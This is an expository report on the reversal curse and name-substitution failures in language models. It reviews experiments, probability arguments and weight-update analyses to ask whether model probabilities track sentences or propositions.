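# The reversal curse and coreferring names: do language models know sentences or facts?

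## The argument from failed reversals and changed names

Large language models are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They pick up facts in the process, and almost any of them will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers disagree about whether such a model has learned something like a belief about Paris or only a good estimate of which words follow which. Two kinds of failure bear on this disagreement. The first is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on a fact in one order fails to produce it in the other order. The second involves coreferring names, which are different names for the same thing. A model may answer a question about a person correctly when the question uses one name and incorrectly when it uses another.

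In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. When they asked who Tom Cruise's mother is, it correctly answered Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When they asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, it failed to produce Tom Cruise. They guess that the training text contains fewer sentences that run from parent to celebrity than from celebrity to parent. "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" is called the forward question, because it gives the item that came first in training and asks for the second, and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" is called the reverse question.

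The example with names comes from a dataset that pairs facts with alternative names for the people and things they concern. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models on its questions in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. One of them, Pythia-12B, answered "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation but "actor" when asked for the occupation of Jack Back, which is a pseudonym of Guetta's.

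GPT-4 and Pythia are old models by now, but newer models still have more trouble with reverse questions than with forward ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) found this in a group of models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

### Tokens, strings and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a score (a "logit") for every token in the vocabulary and then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. If $x_k$ is the score of token $k$, its probability is

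$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k}}{\sum_i e^{x_i}}$$

A user can sharpen or flatten this distribution with a setting called temperature. The formula assumes a temperature of 1, the usual value in training. For "Who directed Fight Club?", the network outputs a long list of probabilities, hopefully with a large one for "David" and a tiny one for "triangle". To generate text, a program draws a token from the list, appends it to the input and runs the network again. After "David", it will probably draw "Fincher".

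In training, an algorithm takes real text, compares the network's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the network to give that token a higher probability. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" therefore raises the probability of "Mary" after "Tom Cruise's mother is". The probability of "Tom" after "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is" also rises only if the network generalises.

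The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it:

$$P(t_1, \dots, t_n \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid s, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $s$ is the prompt. Suppose the model gives "David" a probability of 0.9 and then gives "Fincher" a probability of 0.95 after "David". The string "David Fincher" then has probability 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. Throughout this report, "string probability" means the probability a language model gives to a particular sequence of words, usually as a continuation of a prompt. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) traces the traditional definition of a language model as a probability distribution over finite strings back to Claude Shannon.

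The product of many probabilities below 1 quickly becomes very small. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each, where the whole sequence has a probability of about 0.000014. Computers can round such small numbers down to zero, so researchers work with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied. The log-probability of this sequence is about −11.16. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, −1 means a probability of about 0.37, and −10 means roughly one in 22,000.

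String probability depends on wording as well as on content. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, a model can answer "United States", "USA" or "U.S. of A.", and these strings have to share the available probability. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe what happens when GPT-3 has to choose between two options by their probability. Between "USA" and "Canada" it picks the right one. Replace "USA" with "U.S. of A." and "Canada" wins, because hardly anyone writes "U.S. of A.". Their remedy is to divide by a baseline. If $y$ is the answer, $x$ the full prompt and $x_{\text{domain}}$ a stripped-down prompt such as "the answer is:", the score is

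$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

which measures how much likelier the question makes the answer than it would have been anyway. Grammar raises a similar problem. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, predicted, and confirmed on 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs, that raw probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences have nothing else in common. Comparisons between strings are informative when the strings differ in little besides the thing under study.

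### Credences and the missing bridge

A proposition is the content of a sentence, and it is true or false. Different sentences can express the same proposition, as "Snow is white" and "La neige est blanche" do. Philosophers disagree about what propositions are, and their theories have different implications for some of the cases here. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, from 0 to 1, which is different from a belief about probabilities. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, point out that someone whose credence that Paris is in France is 0.99 believes this very strongly, but need not believe that there is a 99% chance of it.

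Models produce numbers between 0 and 1, which some researchers read as credences. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models revise their beliefs as probability theory prescribes. They measured how the probability of the tokens in a phrase such as "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is" changed when they added a sentence of evidence to the prompt. They grant that it is unclear whether such token probabilities accurately represent the beliefs that would guide action.

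Keeling and Street doubt the practice in general. They argue that when scientists attribute credences to language models, they mean literally that the model has a real state that helps to explain its behaviour. They think it is plausible that models have such states, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Even if models do have them, the usual ways of measuring them may go wrong. These are to ask the model for a percentage, to ask the same question a hundred times and count the answers, or to read off the probability of a token such as "Yes" or "True". The third method measures the probabilities of tokens, which are bits of syntax, whereas credences belong to propositions. It therefore needs a principle that connects the two, and Keeling and Street consider three.

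Keeling and Street reject three ways of deriving a model's credence from its token probabilities. The simplest equates the model's credence that Fincher directed *Fight Club* with the probability of "Yes" after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?". This ignores, for no good reason, other affirmative answers such as "yes", "sure" and "absolutely". The second adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, but some probability always goes to irrelevant tokens, such as "Basingstoke", so the totals for yes and no fall short of 1. The third divides the affirmative total by the sum of the affirmative and negative totals. This leaves out "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the proposition, and a principle that counts "Yes" because of its meaning cannot consistently exclude them. It is also unclear how to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability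 of "probably" into one number.

Hofweber and colleagues defend almost exactly the principle that Keeling and Street reject. They call it the Minimal Assent Connection. Let $as(p)$ be the total probability of all the ways of assenting after "Is it the case that $p$?", and $ds(p)$ the total for all the ways of dissenting. The model's credence in $p$ is then

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

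They deliberately leave out answers that comment on the speaker's own confidence. They treat "I am quite sure that $p$" as two statements, $p$ and a remark about how sure the speaker is, and count only the first as assent. This is reasonable for "I am quite sure", but it works less well for "probably $p$", which contains no unqualified assertion of $p$ to separate.

Keeling and Street raise another objection, which matters more for reversals and names. A model can give different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although the two questions mean the same thing. Any principle that derives the model's credence from only one of them arbitrarily favors that wording. The Minimal Assent Connection has the same problem. Its left-hand side mentions a proposition, but someone has to put $p$ into words to compute the right-hand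 side, and the model may well give different probabilities after "Is it the case that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer?" and after "Is it the case that Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise?".

### The argument

Keeling and Street conclude only that it is unclear how to get from output probabilities to credences. The reversal curse and the failures with coreferring names suggest a stronger conclusion, that the probabilities do not concern propositions at all. The argument for this stronger conclusion has three premises.

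1. If a model's probabilities expressed credence in propositions, then learning a fact from one sentence would raise the probability of other sentences that express the same proposition, allowing for how common each wording is.
2. A reversed sentence, or a sentence with a coreferring name in place of the original name, expresses the same proposition.
3. In actual models, the probability of such a sentence often does not rise.

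Therefore the model's probabilities attach to sentences, and not to the propositions that those sentences express.

Premise 1 is based on the idea that a believer has one credence per proposition. If the probabilities of several sentences all depend on that credence, then whatever raises it should raise them all. The probabilities need not be equal, because wording also affects them, and the premise allows for this. For example, "U.S. of A." will stay less probable than "United States" however sure the model is.

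Berglund and colleagues give a different reason, which doesn't depend on belief, to expect the probability of the reversed sentence to rise. People vary the order of their sentences, so text that contains "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" is more likely than other text to also contain "The first woman to travel to space was Valentina Tereshkova". A model that had learned this pattern would raise the probability of the second sentence after training on the first. If the probability doesn't rise, the model has failed at predicting text as well as at forming beliefs. They also give a reason for caution about the premise. Models learn to predict what people would write, which is not always what is true, so a model could in principle have drawn the reverse conclusion without its output showing it.

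Premise 2 is most secure for sentences like the ones about Tereshkova. If A is identical to B, then B is identical to A, so Berglund and colleagues treat the reversed statement as logically equivalent to the original. The equivalence is a little looser in the Cruise example, because "son" adds that Cruise is male, but this matters little to the argument. The premise is less secure for coreferring names. "David Guetta is a DJ" and "Jack Back is a DJ" ascribe the same occupation to the same man. But a person who had never heard that Jack Back is Guetta could accept the first and doubt the second without being confused, and some philosophers conclude that the two sentences express different claims.

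The best evidence for premise 3 comes from experiments with invented people. Berglund and colleagues trained models on made-up facts that put the name before the description, then prompted them with the description and measured the probability of the name. The correct name was no more likely than a random name from the same set. Comparing names after the same prompt is one way to allow for wording, and the models could not have seen the facts before because the people are fictitious. The Jack Back case is weaker evidence because Nishida and colleagues compared the answers that models gave under two names when they were already trained. They did not train a model on a sentence about Guetta and check the effect on the matching sentence about Jack Back. Premise 3 applies only to facts learned in training. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 can easily work out "B is A" when "A is B" is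 in the prompt.

### Three readings of the failures

Even if all three premises are true, the argument does not establish the string-bound reading, on which the model has learned only how likely certain sentences are and has no further state that represents the fact. The conclusion concerns the model's probabilities, and a model could have other states that its probabilities reflect poorly.

The argument from reversals and names relies on how trained models behave in tests. A simpler argument for the string-bound reading holds that models can represent only strings because they learned from strings. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to linguists who dismiss language models, compares this to concluding that people can represent only sounds because they learn language from sounds. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe a related mistake,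 the "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a system trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens. Both objections seem right, but neither applies to the argument from reversals and names, which uses the kind of evidence that Millière and Buckner think must settle such disputes.

Defenders of the limited-retrieval reading reject premise 1. In their view, the model has a state representing the fact but fails to retrieve it for some questions, so the probability of a sentence can stay flat even when the model has stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues distinguish encoding, which is storing a fact in the model's weights, from recall, which is producing the answer to a question when the answer is not supplied. An error may come from a failure of either. By their test, a model encodes a fact if it reproduces the fact in a context like the one it probably learned it from.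 In their example, a model may be able to say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but not which famous band first played there. Failed reversals are then failures of recall. Millière and Buckner draw the same distinction more generally, noting that a model may perform poorly at something it has the competence to do because an unrelated factor interferes.

A defender of this reading could accept the conclusion about output probabilities and still hold that a model's knowledge consists of more than those probabilities. This may make the position too easy to hold, because any wrong answer could be explained as a failure to retrieve a stored fact. Supporting the reading requires evidence of the stored fact that does not depend on the question the model got wrong. One example is recognition, in which the model picks out or affirms the right answer when it is supplied.

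The cue-bound reading lies between these two. On this reading, knowledge carries over to new wordings but stays tied to the name or direction from which the model learned it. Its defenders can accept premise 3 for the cases it mentions, reversals and changed names, but they deny that it holds for rewordings in general. If it doesn't, the conclusion is too strong. If a rewording that keeps the same name and order does become likelier, the probabilities are not attached to single sentences, even if they are attached to something narrower than a proposition. Results on names fit this reading fairly well. Nishida and colleagues conclude that memory for facts is "neither purely surface-specific nor fully surface-invariant". How often an entity appears in the training text under any name helps predict whether a model will answer correctly, beyond how often the name in the question appears. If anything,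 this is a looser tie to the name than a strict cue-bound reading would allow.

Models' knowledge seems more closely tied to the direction in which a fact is stated. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models trained with a method that let them answer reverse questions, and found little sign that a single representation served both directions. The models seemed instead to store each direction separately. A defender of the string-bound reading could also cite this result.

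None of the three readings depends on rejecting premise 2. Philosophers of language who think that changing a name can change the proposition do reject it. If they are right, Pythia's two answers about one man are no evidence that its probabilities attach to sentences, and the argument must rest on reversals alone.

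## How the reversal curse was measured

Premise 3, that training on a sentence often fails to raise the probability of its reverse, is hard to test on real people, because outsiders cannot check whether a model's training text also contained the reverse. Berglund and colleagues therefore used invented celebrities in their main experiment. GPT-4 wrote the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random to produce sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes that the random pairing keeps the facts from matching or contradicting anything in the model's original training text.

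### Thirty facts in each order

Berglund and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small dataset. The dataset had three subsets of 30 facts each. One subset always put the name before the description, another always put the description first, and the third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers included the third subset only to show the model that such facts can appear in either order, and they never tested the model on it. Every fact came in 30 paraphrases per order, and every document was one short sentence about one celebrity.

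For each fact in the two single-order subsets, they wrote ten prompts that they had kept out of training. The model gave its most probable continuation, and an answer counted only if it matched the expected words exactly. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got these results, averaged over prompts and training runs:

| Order in training | Accuracy, same order | Accuracy, reverse order |
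|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is lower than the 96.7% partly because a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. Reverse accuracy is at or below the 3.3% that a model would score by guessing among the 30 names. It can fall below chance because the model had learned to produce certain other names after descriptions, and it would score zero if it kept answering with those.

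The same-order results indicate that the model learned more than the exact sentences it was trained on. It got 96.7% on new wordings in one subset, and a model that had learned only how likely the training sentences are would not be expected to do well on those. The wordings may have been a little less new than intended, because "known far and wide for being" appears in the paper both in a sample training sentence and in the list of held-out templates. The description also stayed much the same from one template to the next, so the model could still have learned just a one-way link between a name and a phrase.

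The researchers varied the training settings and repeated the experiment on Llama-7B, a model from Meta, to try to get a better result in reverse. They also enlarged the dataset to 100 facts per subset with 100 paraphrases each, about 40,000 documents in all, and trained the smallest GPT-3 on it. Its reverse accuracy was 0.0% in both directions. Finally, they tried prompt tuning, which trains only extra input vectors that precede the prompt, without changing the model's weights. After prompt tuning on 30 versions of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, Llama-7B predicted her name no better from the right description than from unrelated ones. People also find memorised sequences harder to recite backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no effect in humans as stark as this.

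### The right name against a random name

Exact match is a coarse measure, because training could make "Daphne Barrington" a hundred times more likely after the description without making it the model's top answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared log-probabilities. For each name-first fact, they averaged the log-probability of the right name over ten prompts containing the description, and did the same for a randomly chosen wrong name. In one run of the largest model, the averages were −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for the random one, which correspond to probabilities of about one in 35,000 and one in 29,000.

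"The Reversal Curse" reports 12 training runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. For each run, it compares the log-probabilities the model gave to the correct name and to a random name, using a t-test, which compares averages, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions. Neither test found a significant difference in any run. The smallest p-value was 0.07, in a run where the random name had the higher average. The correct name had the higher average in only one of the 12 runs.

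With 30 facts per run, these tests could have missed a small effect. Judging by the p-values, most runs would have detected an effect if the right name had been roughly three to five times more likely than the random one, but they would probably have missed a 20% increase. After training in the forward direction, however, phrases the model had never seen before became its top answer at least half the time, and a reverse effect close to that size would have been obvious.

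The comparison with a random name is needed because −10.47 means little by itself. An invented full name is improbable after almost any prompt. Comparing the same name before and after training would also mislead, because training on 30 sentences that contain "Daphne Barrington" can make that name more likely everywhere, including after descriptions of other people. Training raises the probability of another invented name from the same dataset by a similar amount. If the right name is more likely than that other name, the model has probably connected it with the description.

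Probability theory shows how much better it should do, if the numbers come from a single joint distribution over facts. Let $A$ be the claim that a certain person is Daphne Barrington, and $B$ the claim that this person directed *A Journey Through Time*. By definition, $P(A \mid B)$ is $P(A \wedge B)/P(B)$, and $P(B \mid A)$ is $P(A \wedge B)/P(A)$. Dividing the first by $P(A)$ and the second by $P(B)$ gives the same thing:

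$$\frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A)} = \frac{P(A \wedge B)}{P(A)\,P(B)} = \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B)}$$

$B$ raises the probability of $A$ by the same factor as $A$ raises the probability of $B$, though the two conditional probabilities can be very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives an example with death rates. Of 275 million Americans alive at the start of 2000, about 16.6 million were 75 or older, 2.4 million died that year, and 1.36 million were in both groups. So 8.2% of people 75 or older died, while 57% of the people who died were 75 or older. But both percentages are about 9.4 times the corresponding figures for the whole population, which are its death rate and its share of people 75 or older.

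The same arithmetic applies to Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Suppose that of 100,000 articles, 1,000 mention Cruise, 100 mention Pfeiffer and 90 mention both. An article that mentions Cruise then has a 9% chance of mentioning Pfeiffer, while one that mentions Pfeiffer has a 90% chance of mentioning Cruise. Each name makes the other 90 times more likely, but someone who had absorbed these articles as one body of information would find the reverse question, which asks for Pfeiffer's son, much easier than the one that asks for Cruise's mother.

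For two competing names, $A$ and $A^*$, the rule becomes

$$\frac{P(A \mid B)}{P(A^* \mid B)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(A^*)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B \mid A^*)}$$

If the names are equally likely to begin with, the first factor on the right is 1. After successful forward training, the second factor should be very large, because the correct name now strongly predicts the description and the random name does not. The left side should then be very large too, but in the run with −10.47 and −10.28 it was about 0.83.

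### Why the model breaks no axiom

It is tempting to conclude that the model's probabilities are incoherent. They aren't, because "A is B" and "B is A" are different strings, and a language model's distribution is over strings. Suppose a tiny model can produce only four texts:

| Text | Probability |
|---|---|
| Tereshkova is the first woman in space | 0.60 |
| Tereshkova is a cosmonaut | 0.10 |
| The first woman in space is Tereshkova | 0.01 |
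| The first woman in space is Sally Ride | 0.29 |

After "Tereshkova is", the probability of "the first woman in space" is 0.60/0.70, or 0.86. After "The first woman in space is", the probability of "Tereshkova" is 0.01/0.30, or 0.03. This model shows the reversal curse strongly, but it satisfies every axiom of probability, because its four probabilities add up to 1 and the conditional probabilities follow from them in the normal way.

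The ratio rule does not connect 0.86 with 0.03 because they concern different events: 0.86 is for texts that end with "the first woman in space", and 0.03 is for texts that begin with it. The rule does hold within one set of events. Every text in the table that ends with "the first woman in space" begins with "Tereshkova", so that ending raises the probability of that beginning from 0.70 to 1, a factor of 1.43. The beginning raises the probability of the ending by the same factor, from 0.60 to 0.86.

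*The Factorization Curse* (2024) gives a general form of the point about order. The product that gives a string's probability need not run from left to right. For a string $x$ of $D$ tokens, one can take the tokens in any of $D!$ orders. If $\sigma$ is the chosen order, then

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{D} \log p\left(x_{\sigma(t)} \mid x_{\sigma(<t)}\right)$$

The probability of a string can be written as a product of conditional probabilities, taking the words in any order, and for a true joint distribution all these products are equal. A network trained from left to right has been trained to predict in only one order, and its predictions in another may be poor. Even a network that could fill in the beginning of "… is the first woman in space" would only be completing that string. The reverse question puts the description first, so it requires the probability of a different string.

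The contradiction arises when someone reads the probabilities as credences. The tiny model would then have a credence of 0.86 that Tereshkova was the first woman in space and a credence of 0.03 in the same proposition, but probability theory requires equal credences in equivalent propositions. (The 0.86 is a crude estimate, since some of the probability goes to "a cosmonaut", which is also true of her.) A defender of the string-bound reading can't say the model has inconsistent beliefs, because on that reading it has no credences. But the defender can say that treating the probabilities as credences makes the model an incoherent believer, which is a reason to doubt that treatment. The model may still be bad at predicting text, and this one surely is, since it gives Sally Ride a higher probability than Tereshkova.

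### A converse is more than a swap of words

*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) argues against expecting models to reverse sentences, because sentences in natural language are rarely reversible. "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something very different from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". Similarly, "night and day" suggests a contrast, while "day and night" suggests something that never stops. Models learn from such language, so it would be odd if they learned that sentences are symmetric.

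This is a good objection to swapping words. Swapping the names in "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" gives a falsehood, and a model that made it likelier would be making a mistake. A fair test uses the converse of the relation. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the converse $R^{-1}$ of a relation $R$ by

$$R^{-1}xy \iff Ryx \quad \text{for all } x, y$$

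If $R$ is "is a child of", then $R^{-1}$ is "is a parent of", so a fair reversal of the Cruise sentence puts Pfeiffer first and also changes the relation. English often has no word for the exact converse, as with "son" in the Cruise example, so the same work pairs relations by their ordinary meaning without requiring strict logical equivalence.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) defines the curse as a gap between $aRb$ and $bR^{-1}a$. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) warn that when the original fact does not support the reversed question, a model that passes the test may only be reversing statements it should not reverse.

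The invented celebrities pass this check. Each description is meant to fit exactly one person, so "is" expresses identity, and the reversed sentence is also true. The prompts were ordinary ways of asking or saying who someone is. The objection still applies to the evidence a model learns from. Most sentences of the form "X is Y" are like "the apple is red" and give no support for "red is the apple", so a model has to notice that "the director of" picks out one person before it can safely reverse anything. The training data included facts stated in both orders, which should have helped with that but didn't.

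### Real celebrities and their parents

Berglund and colleagues used a looser test for GPT-4. They asked it to name the parents of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film database IMDb. It identified a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each parent, and it gave the celebrity's name for 33% of them.

The 79% covers all the parents the researchers asked for, but the 33% covers only the parents GPT-4 had already named, so its forward accuracy on those 1,573 pairs is 100% by construction. This selection makes the gap look larger than it would on a neutral list. The researchers also asked ten times and accepted one success, because a parent may have several children and a sibling's name would be a true answer that didn't count. This made the gap look smaller. Averaged over single attempts, the 33% falls to 28%.

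OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could have lowered its scores because most parents of film stars are private individuals. The prompt also included an example in which the right response to a question about someone's mother was "I don't know". Berglund and colleagues therefore tested the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, and all of them were much better at naming the parent than the child. This suggests that privacy training is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The exact scores are less certain, since small changes to the prompt could raise them.

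The harder problem is that nobody could check the training text. If the researchers guessed the order of its sentences correctly, the result is an instance of the reversal curse. But the names of many parents may have occurred so rarely that the model barely recognised them in any position. Berglund and colleagues therefore call their conclusions from this test tentative. Calderon and colleagues later addressed part of the problem by first checking whether a model had stored a fact.

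### Reversed instructions and facts in the prompt

A third experiment used instructions instead of facts. Berglund and colleagues made 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about a favourite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". They wrote each pair as an instruction to give that answer to that question, with the question first in one version of the training data and the answer first in the other. For 1,000 pairs, the data also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. They then tested whether the model answered the other 100 questions as instructed.

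Llama-1 models of three sizes gave the instructed answer more than 80% of the time if the instruction had put the question first, and less than 7% of the time if it had put the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case were probably guesses, since the questions give some hint of the kind of answer required. An instruction is not true or false, so the models can't have failed because they didn't believe the converse of a fact. The result suggests that the order effect is a general feature of how these models learn from text, not only of how they learn facts.

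The order effect disappears when the fact is in the prompt. The researchers gave GPT-3 three worked examples, then a sentence in one order, and asked for the item that came first. It was right 100% of the time in seven of eight combinations of model size and direction, and 96.67% of the time in the other. GPT-3 can therefore process reversed questions well enough to answer them, but this task is much easier because the model only has to copy the answer from the prompt. Jeon and colleagues make the same distinction. They say that step-by-step reasoning can help a model use evidence available to it, but does not guarantee that the model can retrieve a fact from its weights when the question is reversed.

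The reversal curse persists in newer models that are better at reasoning. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5 4B, a small reasoning-oriented model, on parent-child pairs given in one order. The model correctly answered at least 99% of the forward questions and at most 3% of the reverse ones.

### Influence functions

The curse could be a side effect of fine-tuning on a few thousand artificial sentences, which is unlike a language model's original training. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, report evidence from models that had only their original training. An influence function estimates how adding a given sequence to the training data would change the log-probability of a given completion. Researchers can use it to estimate which training texts most affect an output without retraining the model.

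"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" estimated how much individual training texts influenced the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", completed by "George Washington", the most influential texts all contained both the name and a phrase about the first president. The phrase consistently came before the name, even for the larger models, where the wording of the influential texts varied a good deal.

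To test whether order mattered, Grosse and colleagues wrote training sequences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Reworded sequences kept their influence as long as they preserved the meaning and put the name last. Changing the meaning reduced the influence, and so did putting the name first, although some influence remained. That remaining influence stayed the same when they deleted the phrase about the presidency from the name-first sentence, so it had come from the string "Zorald Pfaff". Comparison with a random name is designed to remove this effect.

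These results fit the cue-bound reading well, since the influences survived rewording and were sensitive to meaning, but only in one direction.

The effect also appears in translation, where identity is not at issue. For an English passage followed by its Mandarin translation, the most influential texts also mostly had English first. Reversing the order of the languages in those texts usually cut their influence by a factor of ten or more. In one example the influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030, but the Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020, so the English that followed it added little.

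The method is seriously limited because it estimates the effect of a small change close to the model's final weights, and considers only some of those weights. Grosse and colleagues accept that a full course of training might teach a model to generalise across orders in a way their estimates would miss.

### Models trained from scratch

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography began with the person's name and gave their birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They also trained the models to answer reverse questions about half of the people, then tested them on the other half. The models had therefore been trained on many examples of the kind of question used in the test, unlike GPT-3 in the experiment on invented celebrities.

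Accuracy on the other half was close to zero, even on the easiest of the ten tasks, which supplied every attribute and asked only for a first name. It stayed close to zero when the training data contained five versions of each biography, with the sentences shuffled and the full name at the start of every sentence, and when the researchers used 50 times as much data and models more than five times as large. Accuracy improved only when they moved the name so that some of the attributes came before it. They say the question then no longer reverses the order of training.

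The models did much better on forward questions, but only when the training data was varied. If they had seen each biography in a single wording, they correctly answered about 9.7% of forward questions about new people after fine-tuning. With five wordings and shuffled sentences, they correctly answered over 96%. Something close to the string-bound reading may therefore be right for facts that a model has seen in only one form. Varied wording makes recall depend less on the particular sentence, but no amount of variation in these experiments reduced its dependence on the order in which the fact was stated.

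Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models cannot do this kind of reverse search. Their evidence supports this only for models trained from left to right on text in one order. They found a similar gap in GPT-4, which gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8%. However, this task tests memory for a sequence, since the preceding sentence is not the converse of the one that follows it.

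GPT-4 could work around the reversal curse to find the preceding verse in the Bible. Given a verse, it could write down the verse's number, subtract one, and produce the verse with that number. This works because online Bibles are so common that verse numbers appear both before and after the verses in its training text. GPT-4 had stored the preceding verse and could reach it in two steps, each in an order it had been trained on.

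## Why learning one order does not teach the other

The simplest explanation of the reversal curse is that training never requires the model to predict in the reverse order. Suppose the training text is "A is B", where A and B are names of one token each. Training makes "is" more likely after "A", and "B" more likely after "A is". A left-to-right model predicts each token using only the tokens before it. Since "B" comes after "A", no step in this text trains the model to predict "A" from "B".

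### Which weights change

Jeon and colleagues work this out exactly for a model with a single layer. Let $Y_{B,A}$ be the weight with which the input token A raises the score of B as the next token, and let $\beta_A$ be the share of the model's attention that goes to A. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which here is $L = -\log p(B)$. The slopes of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{B,A}} = -\beta_A\,(1-p(B)), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{C,A}} = \beta_A\,p(C), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial Y_{D,B}} = 0$$

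where $C$ is any token other than B, and $D$ is any token at all. Training moves each weight against its slope. The weight from A to B goes up, the weights from A to everything else go down, and the weights from B stay where they were. The answer to the reverse question depends on one of those, $Y_{A,B}$.

A model with a vocabulary of four tokens and all weights at zero gives B a probability of 25% after A, and A a probability of 25% after B. One training step on the text "A B", with all attention on A and a step size of 1, adds 0.75 to the weight from A to B and subtracts 0.25 from the other three weights from A. The probability of B after A rises to about 48%, while the probability of A after B does not change. With more steps, the first probability approaches 100% and the second stays at 25%. Jeon and colleagues prove this for two-token texts and a vocabulary of any size, following a similar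 proof by Zhu and colleagues for three-token texts.

Larger networks have many layers and use each weight for many facts, so training on "A is B" could still change the answer to the reverse question. The proof shows only that changing that answer does not itself lower the loss.

A longer text may name A again after mentioning B, and then the model does have to predict A from context that includes B. But the slope contains the factor $1-p$, so training on a token that the model can already predict barely changes the model. A model can often predict a repeated name by copying it from earlier in the text, which may be why Allen-Zhu and Li got no improvement on reverse questions when they put the full name at the start of every sentence of a biography.

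### A lookup that starts from the subject

Nearly all language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) describes factual recall as a lookup. When a left-to-right model reads "France's capital is", the feed-forward layers add attributes of France, such as its capital and its language, at the position of "France". The model has not yet read "capital" at that point. It selects the requested attribute later, at the last position.

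In this picture the vector at "France" is a key $k$, and a weight matrix $W$ turns it into a value $Wk$ that contains the attributes. Researchers have used the idea to edit single facts without retraining the model. To store a new value $z^*$ under the key, an editor such as ROME replaces $W$ with

$$W' = W + (z^* - Wk)\,\hat{k}^{\top}, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{C^{-1}k}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

where $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Because $\hat{k}^{\top}k = 1$, the new matrix gives exactly $W'k = z^*$. For any other key $k'$, the output changes by $(z^* - Wk)\,\hat{k}^{\top}k'$, which is close to zero unless $k'$ resembles $k$.

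An editor wants this, since a change to France should not affect Spain. It also makes the edit one-way. Suppose someone edits the model to give Lyon as the capital of France. The question "Lyon is the capital of which country?" produces a key at "Lyon" that has little in common with the key at "France", so the model's answer stays the same.

Tests of editing methods support this. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) introduced the BAKE benchmark, which tests edits in both directions, and found that most methods did badly in the reverse direction. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) describes this as a problem for all editing algorithms. According to Guo and colleagues, published editing methods for left-to-right models improve accuracy on BAKE's reverse questions by less than three percentage points.

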